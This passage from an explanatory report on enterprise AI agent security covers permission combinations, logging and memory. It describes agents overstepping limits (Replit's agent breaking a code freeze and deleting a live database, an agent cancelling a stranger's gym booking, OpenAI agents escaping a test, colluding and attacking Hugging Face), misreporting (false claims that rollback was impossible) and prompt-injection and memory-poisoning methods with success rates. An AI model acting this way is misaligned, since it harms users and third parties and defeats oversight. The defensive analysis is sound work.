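Even an agent with carefully chosen permissions can combine permitted actions in harmful ways. If the software checks each action separately, it will allow any sequence of them. A rule such as "send nothing outside the company after reading the salary file" depends on the order of the actions, so a list of permitted actions cannot express it. The administrator has to forbid reading the file, forbid sending anything outside the company, or accept that the agent can read the file and then send data out. Kaptein and colleagues propose policies that apply to the whole sequence instead.

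Spending limits have the same weakness. If the chairs agent could release payments of up to €5,000 without a manager's approval, it could pay the €6,180 invoice in two payments of €3,090. Each would pass the check, and the agent could try this without any bad intention after the system had refused the full amount.

Repetition can also turn a minor annoyance into harm. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, used OpenClaw to send himself a daily news digest and then gave it access to iMessage. OpenClaw sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

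EchoLeak, a flaw that the firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, showed how an attacker could exploit a combination of permissions. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. The attacker could email an employee instructions for the model to put confidential material into the web address of an image. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search could retrieve that email along with confidential material. If Copilot followed the instructions, the employee's browser would try to load the image, which would send the address, including the confidential material, to the attacker.

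The employee didn't have to click anything. Copilot was designed to search the mailbox, and assistants often include links and images in their answers. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw and said it knew of no customers harmed this way.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025, Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an indirect prompt injection can make it find the private data and send it, as happened with Copilot. Willison advises removing at least one. An agent that summarises emails from strangers but can't send anything, load an image or open a link has no obvious way to leak what it reads.

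Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, extends the idea to attacks that don't steal data. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, Meta says a person or another reliable check has to approve what the agent does.

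The chairs example shows what the wider third property adds. If the agent obeyed the hidden line about bank details in the supplier's PDF, it would send no private data outside, so the trifecta, which is about theft, wouldn't cover this. The Rule of Two would, because the agent reads an outsider's document, has access to the accounts and can change them. Willison welcomed the rule but objected to its treatment of one pair of properties, because an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even without access to anything private.

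The PocketOS agent passes both tests. It had access to sensitive systems and could change them, but none of the reports mention hostile text in the code it was reading. It lacked one part of the trifecta and had only two of Meta's three properties, so under the Rule of Two it could work without supervision. It deleted the database in nine seconds. A company that used either rule as its whole checklist would have approved the agent. This isn't really a flaw in the rules, because both are defences against prompt injection, and Meta presents its own as a supplement to least privilege.

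Arguably, a programming agent almost always reads some outside text, such as the documentation of a public software package, and so has all three properties. The rule would then have required a person to supervise the agent, and that person might have saved the database. This would have been luck, though, because the person would have been watching for an attack, and there was none.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

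In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. The project's live database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

The agent had direct access to this database while developing the application. In its account of the incident, SaaStr calls this the biggest problem and admits that it had never expected the preview and development versions to use the same database. The agent had no separate copy in which it could make mistakes safely.

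Lemkin had imposed a code freeze, telling the agent not to change anything without his permission. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only text in the conversation, and the agent kept the same access to the database. After some queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands that wiped the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) recounts that Lemkin tried another freeze two days after reporting the deletion, and the agent broke it within seconds. He concluded that such products had no way to enforce a freeze.

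The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, was impossible. The rollback worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently. He told Fortune that he would now challenge an agent that made such a claim.

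Many reports repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of what happened, because the model generated the explanation after the event and made a false statement about the rollback in the same conversation. The agent's access to the live database is better established, since both the customer and the company describe it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollbacks and a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit now gives each published application its own live database. An agent that ignores a freeze during development should therefore damage only the development database, unless someone has also given it a login to the live one.

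### The gym waiting list

Andrew Bird, who works for an AI company in Melbourne, asked OpenClaw, running on Claude Opus 4.6, to book places in popular gym classes. He talked to it through WhatsApp. This happened in April 2026, according to a BBC report that SigmaLive republished as *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, but the story became widely known only in August, when Australia's ABC covered it.

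Bird had allowed the agent to act for him in the gym's booking system. The agent found that it could book classes months before the gym meant to offer them. Bird was fourth on a waiting list, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent reported that it had tested a cancellation on the person in first place and that the test had worked, so Bird was now third.

The reports disagree about the order of events. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, citing the ABC, says the agent had cancelled the booking before Bird asked to move up. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and the BBC place the cancellation after his request. He did not ask the agent to remove anyone in either version. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Bird had asked for something no legitimate feature offered, but this criticism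 is fair only if the request came first.

Bird told the agent to put the person back, and it couldn't. The gym's software refused requests to make a booking or join a waiting list on behalf of someone else, but it didn't check whether a user had the right to cancel, so the agent had been able to remove a stranger from the list. The stranger would have had to rejoin at the back, and nobody appears to have told them. At Bird's request, the agent wrote to the software provider to report the flaw.

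The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described the incident as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the literal goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. It advised people to keep agents to low-risk tasks and review what they do, especially where other users might be affected. But a gym booking would have seemed low-risk to most people, and Bird had good reason to think it was.

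Bird had not handed over an administrator's key, as PocketOS had unknowingly done. The agent apparently had only an ordinary member's access, but the gym's server accepted a request that it should have refused. The server was the confused deputy, since it had permission to edit everyone's bookings and used it on behalf of a member who lacked that permission. The normal booking page would presumably never have shown a member a button for cancelling someone else's place, but the agent sent its requests directly to the server.

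In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, a post he later deleted, Bird wrote that by giving the agent permission to act he "also got blast radius". He still thought the permissions were worth granting. An organization can limit its own tokens and accounts, but it can't inspect the permission checks at every supplier its agents deal with. If the chair supplier's ordering system had the same flaw, the clerk's agent could use only the clerk's ordinary login to cancel another customer's delivery and get the 40 chairs sooner.

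## What changes when an agent remembers?

The PocketOS agent found the token and deleted the database within a single task, so an engineer could look for the cause in that task's record. If an agent has memory, the cause may be something it read weeks earlier, in another session. In the chairs example, the agent didn't question the €180 delivery charge because of a note from March. Someone who looked only at the clerk's request, the order and the invoice wouldn't see why.

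### How an entry gets in and comes back

Memory doesn't change the model itself, only the text it reads. Products save this text in several forms, and many combine them.

| Kind of memory | What it holds | How it returns to the context window |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation summary | A shortened version of earlier work | The harness puts it in place of the full conversation |
| Saved facts about a user | Preferences, contacts, standing requests | The harness often adds all of them to every session |
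| Searchable store | Notes, extracted facts or whole past sessions | Software looks for entries that resemble the request |
| Files the agent writes for itself | Working notes and step-by-step procedures, often called skills | The agent opens the file, or the harness loads it |

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes the memory cycle with two formulas. Before session t, the software retrieves cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the user's request, Mₜ₋₁ is the memory as the previous session left it, and ρ is the search. The agent then works with both the request and the retrieved text. Afterwards the software updates the memory to Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ), where τₜ is the record of the session, including everything the agent read. If the agent reads a supplier's PDF, the PDF is part of τₜ, so some of it can end up in Mₜ.

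The search usually works by similarity. A second model turns each entry and each request into a list of numbers, and the software picks the entries whose numbers are closest to those of the request. This finds entries on the same subject, whether or not they are true.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways an entry gets written to memory. The agent may follow an explicit request to remember something, or a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant. The harness may summarise a conversation that has grown too long. Some agents turn a finished task into a procedure for next time, which is riskier because the agent later follows the procedure step by step. Typically, nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and the write to memory.

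### One entry, many sessions

If an agent has no memory, an indirect prompt injection can only affect the session in which the agent reads it. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email claiming that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to an outside address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while an agent with memory might save the claim as a preference and forward every later invoice, even long after the email has left its context window.

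Memory also creates a gap in Meta's Rule of Two, which counts how many of three risky properties an agent has within one session. Suppose the agent reads email from strangers on Monday, with no access to payments, and prepares payments on Tuesday without reading anything from outside. Each session passes the test, but a note saved on Monday can carry a stranger's instruction into Tuesday's work. An administrator could count retrieved memory as untrustworthy input, but then almost every session with memory would start with one of the three properties.

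### From privileged access to an ordinary email

The early experiments assumed an attacker with privileged access. In AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, the attacker wrote records directly into the agent's memory, which few outsiders can do. The records took effect when a later request contained a trigger the attacker had chosen.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker only needs to be an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for everybody. Suppose an attacker wants an agent shared by hospital staff to answer questions about patient A with patient B's records. The attacker asks about A and adds a remark that A's data is now stored under B. The agent reasons accordingly, and the software saves the question and the reasoning together. The attacker then repeats the question,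 shortening the remark each time, until the memory contains an ordinary question about A followed by reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor later asks about A, the software retrieves these records as worked examples and the model copies their reasoning. Across three agents, the attack planted such records 98.2% of the time and produced the wrong reasoning 76.8% of the time.

These rates seem to depend on what else is in the memory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on a health-records agent that retrieved up to three entries per question. When the memory started empty, so that the agent could retrieve only what the attacker had written, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 62% of the time. With six legitimate entries already stored, two of them about the patient in question, the rate fell to 6.67%. Using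 four attack messages instead of two made no significant difference. The test used one pair of patients and small, older models, so the exact figures are unlikely to hold elsewhere.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) studied attackers who have neither an account nor access to the memory and only have to send something the agent will read. The researchers tested office assistants that monitor a mailbox and a calendar. In one example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The assistant saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. The researchers tried 16 scenarios on five memory designs and four language models, after filling each memory with a simulated working week. The assistants stored the hostile text about 98% of the time, and the researchers report that it took effect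 about 60% of the time.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) took documents that a user asks an assistant to read and added a hidden instruction to save a false memory. They used one template for many false memories, some about the user's preferences and others meant to direct the agent's later actions. The table shows results for models that manage their own memory. The last column covers only cases where the false memory was in the context window and the new task was on a related subject.

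| Model | Saved a false preference | Saved a false entry about actions | Acted on an entry about actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much harder to poison than the others, but a false entry in its context still had a good chance of working. Some of the difference between models comes from the software around them. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when it ran in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

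A false entry does harm only if the agent stores, retrieves and uses it. On related tasks, all three steps succeeded between 3% and 66% of the time for entries about actions, depending on the model, and between 41% and 74% for entries about preferences. On unrelated tasks, all three succeeded at most 5% of the time. The researchers also planted memories in 24 of 25 tries on each of the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, but they had chosen attacks that had already worked in the laboratory.

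Yang and colleagues' experiment, from November 2026, is closer to long-term use. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five open-source memory systems, putting hostile text into one tool result and then giving the agent ordinary tasks. When all the tasks were of one kind, such as banking, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks. Text tailored to the memory system raised this to between 9% and 46%.

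When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations and the tasks were mixed, the range was 0% to 5%. The mixed tasks account for only some of this drop. In a system called Letta, the hostile text took effect in about 15% of later mixed tasks if the memory started empty, and in none if it started full.

Torres and colleagues got a much higher figure partly because they followed each attack with the request it was designed for, while Yang and colleagues counted every later task. An attack with a low success rate per task can still affect many users. In a system called Memora with a full memory, the attack worked in 5.3% of later tasks but succeeded at least once in 45% of the runs.

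The design of the memory also matters. Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, running on the same model. HERMES saves more freely and loads its saved memory into every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls for a search. HERMES stored the hostile text in 67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34%. Once stored, the text influenced a later session 65% of the time in HERMES and 17% in OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues conclude that the memory features that help an agent with long jobs also make it easier to poison. That is plausible, but they compared only two agents.

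### Recommendations planted by real companies

Microsoft (2026) found that businesses were already trying to plant recommendations in the memory of their customers' AI assistants. In February, its security researchers reported finding 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies, in 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic. Many of the links sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opened the user's own assistant with a message already filled in, which asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

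All of the senders were real businesses, and one of them sold security products. Free tools for making such buttons are marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many memories the links changed. It says that the links' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that testers could no longer reproduce several behaviours in its own Copilot.

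The possible harm is easy to miss because the result looks like ordinary advice. Microsoft imagines a finance chief who clicks such a button on a blog post and, weeks later, asks the assistant to compare cloud providers. The assistant strongly recommends the company behind the post, and the finance chief signs a contract worth millions.

### Errors without an attacker

An entry can also become false after the software saves it. Suppose that in June the chair supplier starts including delivery in its prices but still adds €180 to an invoice by mistake. The note from March would now keep the agent from flagging the overcharge. Torres and colleagues had to write their own test for facts that change, such as extended deadlines and new contact details, because the closest existing benchmarks didn't focus on such changes.

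If several people share an agent's memory, the agent may tell one of them what another said. A manager might mention to an office agent that an employee's contract won't be renewed. When the employee later asks the agent to plan the autumn shifts, the search could retrieve that note because it is relevant. No permission check fails, because the agent's account can read the whole store. MINJA depends on the same sharing, which also lets one user's entries mislead another.

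Summaries can lose a restriction, as probably happened to Summer Yue's instruction to confirm before deleting emails. Dash and colleagues found that repeating a claim across several inputs helps it survive summarisation, because the model treats repetition as a sign of importance. Repetition got hostile text into OpenClaw's memory 45% of the time and into HERMES's 85%. They didn't measure lost restrictions, but a user typically states a restriction only once, so a summary may drop it and keep material that appears on every page.

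Software that extracts facts could have a similar problem. In Yang and colleagues' test, the Mem0 system kept no trace of the planted text in 39% of runs. This helps when the text is hostile, but a clerk's instruction could disappear in the same way.

### Two copies of one agent

Suppose a company installs the chairs agent in two offices with the same model, instructions and permissions. Three months later, only one copy has the note about delivery charges. Given the same €6,180 invoice, that copy drafts a payment and the other stops to ask. An agent's behaviour also varies by chance between runs, but this difference would persist until someone changed one of the memories.

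A test before release therefore shows only how the agent behaves with the memory the tester used. If that memory is empty, the tester sees the agent as it will be on its first day. Sunil and colleagues' agent looked far more vulnerable with an empty memory than with a few entries. Another agent might look safer than it will be in use, because an empty memory contains no stale facts.

A vendor can't test an agent with every memory its customers will build up. An organization can do somewhat better by copying a working agent's memory, running test tasks against the copy and resetting it after each one, as Torres and colleagues did with their simulated week. The results would apply only to the memory as it was when copied, so the organization would have to repeat the tests as the agent learned more. If an agent starts to misbehave, reinstalling an earlier version of the software may not help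 unless the administrator also restores an earlier memory, which means losing whatever the agent has learned since.

Few published tests seem to cover the security of memory. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) flagged the subject in only 3 of 103 agent benchmarks, though the count is approximate because it was based on keywords.

### What each remedy costs

The easiest defence is to tell the model not to save anything at a document's request. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a simple warning reduced GPT-5.5's rate of saving false preferences only from 99.8% to 94.6%. A warning refined by software reduced it to 1.2%, but attacks adapted to that warning raised it to 15.2%. For Kimi K2.6, adapted attacks raised the rate from 6.2% to 64.6%. Claude and Gemini saved no false preferences under the refined warning, even against adapted attacks.

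Prompt injection filters often miss hostile text that contains no instruction. Dash and colleagues give the example of a document stating that staff normally re-enter their passwords on a particular helpdesk site to stay connected to the wifi. The best filter they tried caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as an explicit command, but only 42.5% of attacks that read like ordinary information. Saving only selected facts isn't a dependable defence either, since *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack designed to get past the selection.

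The software can judge a memory entry better if it records where the entry came from. Dash and colleagues propose this but don't test it. Torres and colleagues' defence uses the source as one of several scores. In its middle setting, a language model rates each candidate entry, and ordinary code computes a vulnerability score V = t × (1 − o). The value of t is 1.0 for instructions and 0.1 for contact details, while o is 1.0 for the user's own statements and 0.2 for an untrusted email. The code rejects any entry with a V of 0.6 or more, so it rejects an instruction from an untrusted email, which scores 0.8.

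But the example Torres and colleagues use to explain their attack, a supposed new address for a colleague, scores only 0.08. It would also pass the separate usefulness check if the model rated it essential, even if the source were completely untrusted. A stricter setting checks directly whether an entry could do harm, and another filter screens entries when the agent retrieves them. The researchers report that the defence greatly reduces attacks while preserving usefulness.

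A strict rule about sources would also discard useful information, because much of what a purchasing agent needs to remember comes from suppliers. It would probably miss the planted recommendations Microsoft described, which arrive in the user's own message box and so appear to come from the user.

Giving each user a separate memory blocks MINJA, unless the attacker takes over someone's account, and it should stop the leak about the employee's contract. But users then no longer benefit from each other's work, which is why Sunil and colleagues consider shared memory necessary in their hospital setting. In the chairs example, every clerk would have to explain the delivery charge separately. Separate memories also don't protect against a hostile document that the user opens.

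Expiry dates limit how long a false or outdated entry can do harm, but they remove correct entries too. If notes lasted 60 days, the one from March would be gone by June, whether or not the supplier had changed its prices. Sunil and colleagues designed a defence in which trust in an entry declines with age. They report that its threshold must be set carefully, because a strict one can block every entry and a loose one lets subtle attacks through.

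People can also review the memory and delete what looks wrong. Microsoft's Copilot lets users see and remove saved memories, and Microsoft advises clearing them from time to time, especially after clicking a questionable link. But reviewing memories takes time, and a false entry may look as reasonable as a true one.

Deleting the original entry may not remove the false information, because an agent that acts on the entry can save it again as part of the new session. In Yang and colleagues' test with untailored text, when the hostile text resurfaced in a session, at least some of it came from later entries in 18% to 40% of cases, depending on the memory system. The copy can also remain after the original's expiry date if the software counts from the day it saved the copy.

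Starting each task without memory prevents all these delayed effects and makes two copies of an agent alike again. The agent can still act on hostile text in the session where it reads it. On all five systems in Yang and colleagues' test, untailored text worked more often in that first session than in later tasks. The user also has to supply everything the agent would otherwise have remembered, and the chairs agent would ask about the delivery charge on every invoice. An organization can keep some of the benefit of memory by giving the agent a short file of notes that a person has checked and that the agent can read but not change. Someone has to write the notes and keep them up to date.

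## What can an organization see of what its agents do?

Suppose an auditor asks in September why the chairs agent drafted a payment of €6,180 for an order worth €6,000. The explanation is in the note from March, but the company will find it only if it knows which agent drafted the payment, what it did during the run and what it retrieved from memory. These facts are usually in different records.

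| Question | Where the answer should be | In the chairs example |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents exist, and who owns them? | An inventory, or registry | The invoice agent, owned by the head of accounts |
| Which identity did the agent act under? | Accounts and access tokens | Its own account in the accounting system, the clerk's session on the supplier's website |
| What did it do in this run? | A trace, the ordered record of one run | It looked up the order, searched its notes, opened the website and created a draft |
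| What did it read from memory or write to it? | A log of memory entries and their versions | It read the note from March |
| What reasons did the model give? | The model's messages, and any reasoning text the vendor provides | It may have mentioned the delivery charge |

### Agents nobody knew about

An employee can install a browser agent in a few minutes, and a department can switch on an agent inside software the company already owns. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 68% of respondents had high confidence in their visibility into AI agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least half of them were highly confident and had also discovered unknown agents. The security company Token Security commissioned the survey, which had 418 responses, according to IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI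 agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026).

Organizations can also lose track of agents they have stopped using. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, found that organizations had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots. Many of these pilots had real access to company systems, and nobody had cancelled their credentials, according to Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research*.

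The usual remedy is a registry of agents. The Cloud Security Alliance wants it to record who owns each agent, where it runs, what it may access and how it proves its identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies add that the organization should regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't listed. A team that forgets to register an agent will then notice the omission when the agent can't log in.

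The rule doesn't catch browser agents that work in the clerk's own session, because the website attributes their actions to the clerk. To find these agents, the company has to check the software and extensions on its computers. Cloud providers now sell agent registries too. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) lists such products from Microsoft and Google but notes that they remain specific to each vendor. A company that buys agents from several vendors may end up with several partial inventories.

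### Whose name is on the action

When agents share keys or use someone else's login, an organization cannot tell which agent acted, so the six agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates.

A separate account for each agent solves only part of this problem. The Cloud Security Alliance says every meaningful action should be traceable to the agent, the person or system that started it, the authorization in force at that moment and the environment in which it ran. For the €6,180 draft, these would be the invoice agent, the clerk, the agent's permission to create drafts and the live accounting system. The account name identifies only the agent. If the agent was acting as a confused deputy, the most important of the four is the person or system that started the action.

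Outside the company, the problem is harder, because the chair supplier can't tell the agent from the clerk. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) proposes agent identifiers, which an agent would attach to its requests or outputs so that the other party knows an agent is involved and which one. The paper also proposes real-time monitoring and activity logs, which record an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation.

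An identifier would let the supplier ask for extra confirmation when an agent edits an address. But an attacker can leave the identifier out, and so can anyone who runs an agent on a home computer. Identifiers are therefore useful mainly for honest parties, unless websites start refusing agents that lack one. To do that, websites would first need a way to recognise those agents.

### A payment task, field by field

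Engineers divide a trace into spans. Each span records one operation, with its start time, end time and a set of named fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard names for these fields so that different monitoring products can read the same records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agent runs, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls. A short trace of the chairs task might contain the following:

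| Span | Field | Value | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent run | `gen_ai.operation.name` | invoke_agent | A run began |
| Agent run | `gen_ai.agent.name` | Invoice agent | Which agent ran |
| Agent run | `gen_ai.agent.version` | 2.3 | Which release of the agent |
| Agent run | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | conv_0917 | Which session the run belongs to |
| Agent run | `gen_ai.data_source.id` | supplier-notes | Which data store it used |
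| Memory search | `gen_ai.operation.name` | retrieval | The software searched a store |
| Model call | `gen_ai.request.model` | The model's exact name | Which model the harness asked for |
| Model call | `gen_ai.response.model` | The model's exact name | Which model answered |
| Model call | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 5,240 | How much text the model read |
| Model call | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Not recorded | Nothing, unless someone has switched it on |
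| Tool call | `gen_ai.tool.name` | create_payment_draft | Which tool ran |
| Tool call | `error.type` | Absent | The tool reported no error |

With this trace, the auditor can see which agent and model were involved, that the software searched the supplier notes before creating the draft, and how long each step took. If the company changed models in August, the trace shows which one handled this invoice.

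The trace doesn't contain the amount, the payee or the text of the note. Those are in the messages, which the conventions make optional to record because they are likely to hold personal data. The data source field identifies the store of notes but not the March entry. Even if the auditor finds the entry, someone may have edited it since.

The standard fields for a model call also don't include who asked for the work, who approved it or which account's credentials the agent used. The manager released the payment in the bank's system with her own login, so that step isn't in the trace. A company can add its own fields. If it also stores the accounting system's draft number in the trace, an investigator can match the trace to the accounting record without guessing from the times.

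Sure suggests recording more about every retrieval: the search query, the identity of the user or agent, whether access was allowed or refused and why, and the identifiers and versions of the sources. Memory entries would also have versions and a recorded origin. The auditor could then read the note as it stood on the day of the payment and see who or what had written it. Sure's paper describes a design, which an organization would still have to build from several products.

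The conventions aren't finished either. OpenTelemetry marks them as in development, and Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the model provider field. OpenTelemetry tells developers of existing tools to keep the older version as the default for now. Two agents in one company may therefore record the same fact under different names, and a search for one name will miss records that use the other. Honeycomb explains how customers can convert the names before the data arrives. It uses Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, as an example, although this agent already sets many of the standard fields.

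### What a full log can still miss

The harness records what it sent to a tool and what came back. It doesn't record what the tool did in between, often because the tool runs on someone else's computer. If a malicious tool also does its advertised job, the trace shows a normal call with a correct result. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may work outside the monitoring boundary, and that faulty tools, like malicious ones, can leak data unnoticed.

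Agents can also start other agents. A purchasing agent might hand the delivery check to one sub-agent and the payment draft to another, and the operator may not see this. An investigator can follow the work only if every sub-agent's spans carry the identifier of the original trace. If one sub-agent runs at an outside service that drops the identifier, the record breaks off there. The agencies describe a chain of planning, retrieval and execution agents, each with a limited job, that wrongly approves a payment. Each agent's log may look reasonable, so the step that caused the error is hard to find.

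The volume of logs is also a problem, because the harness sends the whole prompt again at every step of the agent loop. If each step adds k tokens and a run has n model calls, the last prompt has kn tokens, but a log that stores every prompt in full has k × n(n + 1)/2. With 500 tokens per step and 100 calls, the final prompt is 50,000 tokens long and the log contains about 2.5 million, most of them copies. An engineer can avoid these copies by storing only what is new at each step. But when the harness condenses the conversation, the log must also keep the condensed version, or nobody can tell later whether an instruction such as "confirm first" was still in the prompt.

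Companies save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. If they keep one in a hundred at random, the trace of any particular bad payment has a 99% chance of being discarded. Many systems therefore keep every trace that contains an error. But a payment to the wrong account usually doesn't count as an error, because the tool accepted the request and carried it out.

An agent with enough access could alter the logs of its actions. The agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. They also suggest comparing an agent's reports with system logs from independent monitoring, since a false report is easier to spot if another system, such as the accounting system, has its own record of what happened.

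### What a stated reason is worth

Many models write out reasoning before they act, although vendors often show customers only a summary. If the March note appears in this text, the auditor knows where to look. But the same model generates the text, and there is no guarantee that it includes everything that influenced the action. An explanation the agent gives when asked afterwards, such as the Replit agent's claim that it "panicked", is even weaker evidence.

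Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) put hints about the answer into test questions to see whether models would mention using them in their written reasoning. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its newest model had become harder to monitor.

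An agent's stated reasons are therefore better treated as leads than as findings. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend software that flags differences between what an agent says it intends and what it does. An investigator can also rerun the task in a test environment, several times with the March note and several times without it, since runs vary by chance. If the agent stops to ask about the €180 only when the note is missing, the note is probably why it didn't ask the first time, whatever reason it gave. This method requires a copy of everything the model read in the original run, which the default trace doesn't keep.

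### Two breaches and their late discovery

A 2026 incident with an OpenAI agent shows how long an operator can fail to notice what its agents have done. In June, an agent researching public spending on medicines got unauthorized access to an Australian Government portal for Medicare statistics, including files that weren't public. The agent apparently didn't reach personal medical information, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). OpenAI discovered the access only in August and notified the government in September. For at least a month, the company didn't know about the access, so it couldn't warn the portal's owners or check whether other agents had done the same.

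In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test with reduced safeguards and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

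METR could count the messages afterwards, so a good deal of evidence had survived. But there seems to have been no alarm while the agents were still writing to each other. An inventory and separate identities might have helped OpenAI recognise its own agents sooner, but neither would have raised an alarm.

These agents belonged to a laboratory, and an invoice agent is unlikely to organize hundreds of others, so they aren't a guide to how often office agents go wrong. But slow detection is also common in ordinary companies. In the survey by Enterprise Management Associates, only 32% of organizations could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, and 55% needed hours and manual work. Seven of the 202 respondents said they most often heard of such actions first from a customer or partner, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents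 Act Out of Scope*. Cequence, which sponsored the survey, sells software that monitors agents.

A separate survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix found that organizations take about seven hours to detect an insider incident, whether a person or an agent caused it, and another eight to respond. Both times are much longer than the nine seconds the PocketOS incident took.

### Why survey figures disagree

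*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In it, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Both answers can be true, since a company may know that its invoice agent can reach the accounting system without having a record of each draft the agent makes.

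In the same survey, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. The results come with comments from a vice president of Illumio, which has an interest in the findings because it sells software for limiting which systems can connect to each other. The respondents judged themselves, and nobody appears to have checked whether the 49% could produce such an audit.

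Other surveys give lower figures when the question is stricter. The research unit of Rubrik, which sells recovery software, surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, and only 23% reported full visibility into their agents. The unit thought even this figure was probably too high, according to IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen*. *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), published by Economist Enterprise with Rubrik's support, found that two-thirds of organizations lacked full visibility. In a March 2026 survey of 302 security chiefs by the consultancy BCG and the research firm GLG, about 23% were already using monitoring and logging for agents, while a larger group was still piloting it.

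Knowledge is also uneven within companies. In a 2025 survey by the identity company SailPoint, 52% of companies said they could track and audit all the data their agents used or shared. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* (2025), IT departments were the best informed about agents' access to data, at 71%, compared with 47% for compliance teams, 39% for legal teams and 34% for executives. The people who have to answer an auditor's questions may therefore depend on colleagues who understand the systems but didn't decide what the agent was for.

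I would not put much weight on any single percentage.

### What vendors tell their buyers

A company that buys an agent can see only what the vendor records and shares. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in 2026, documents 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. It found that most developers disclose little about safety, evaluations and effects on society.

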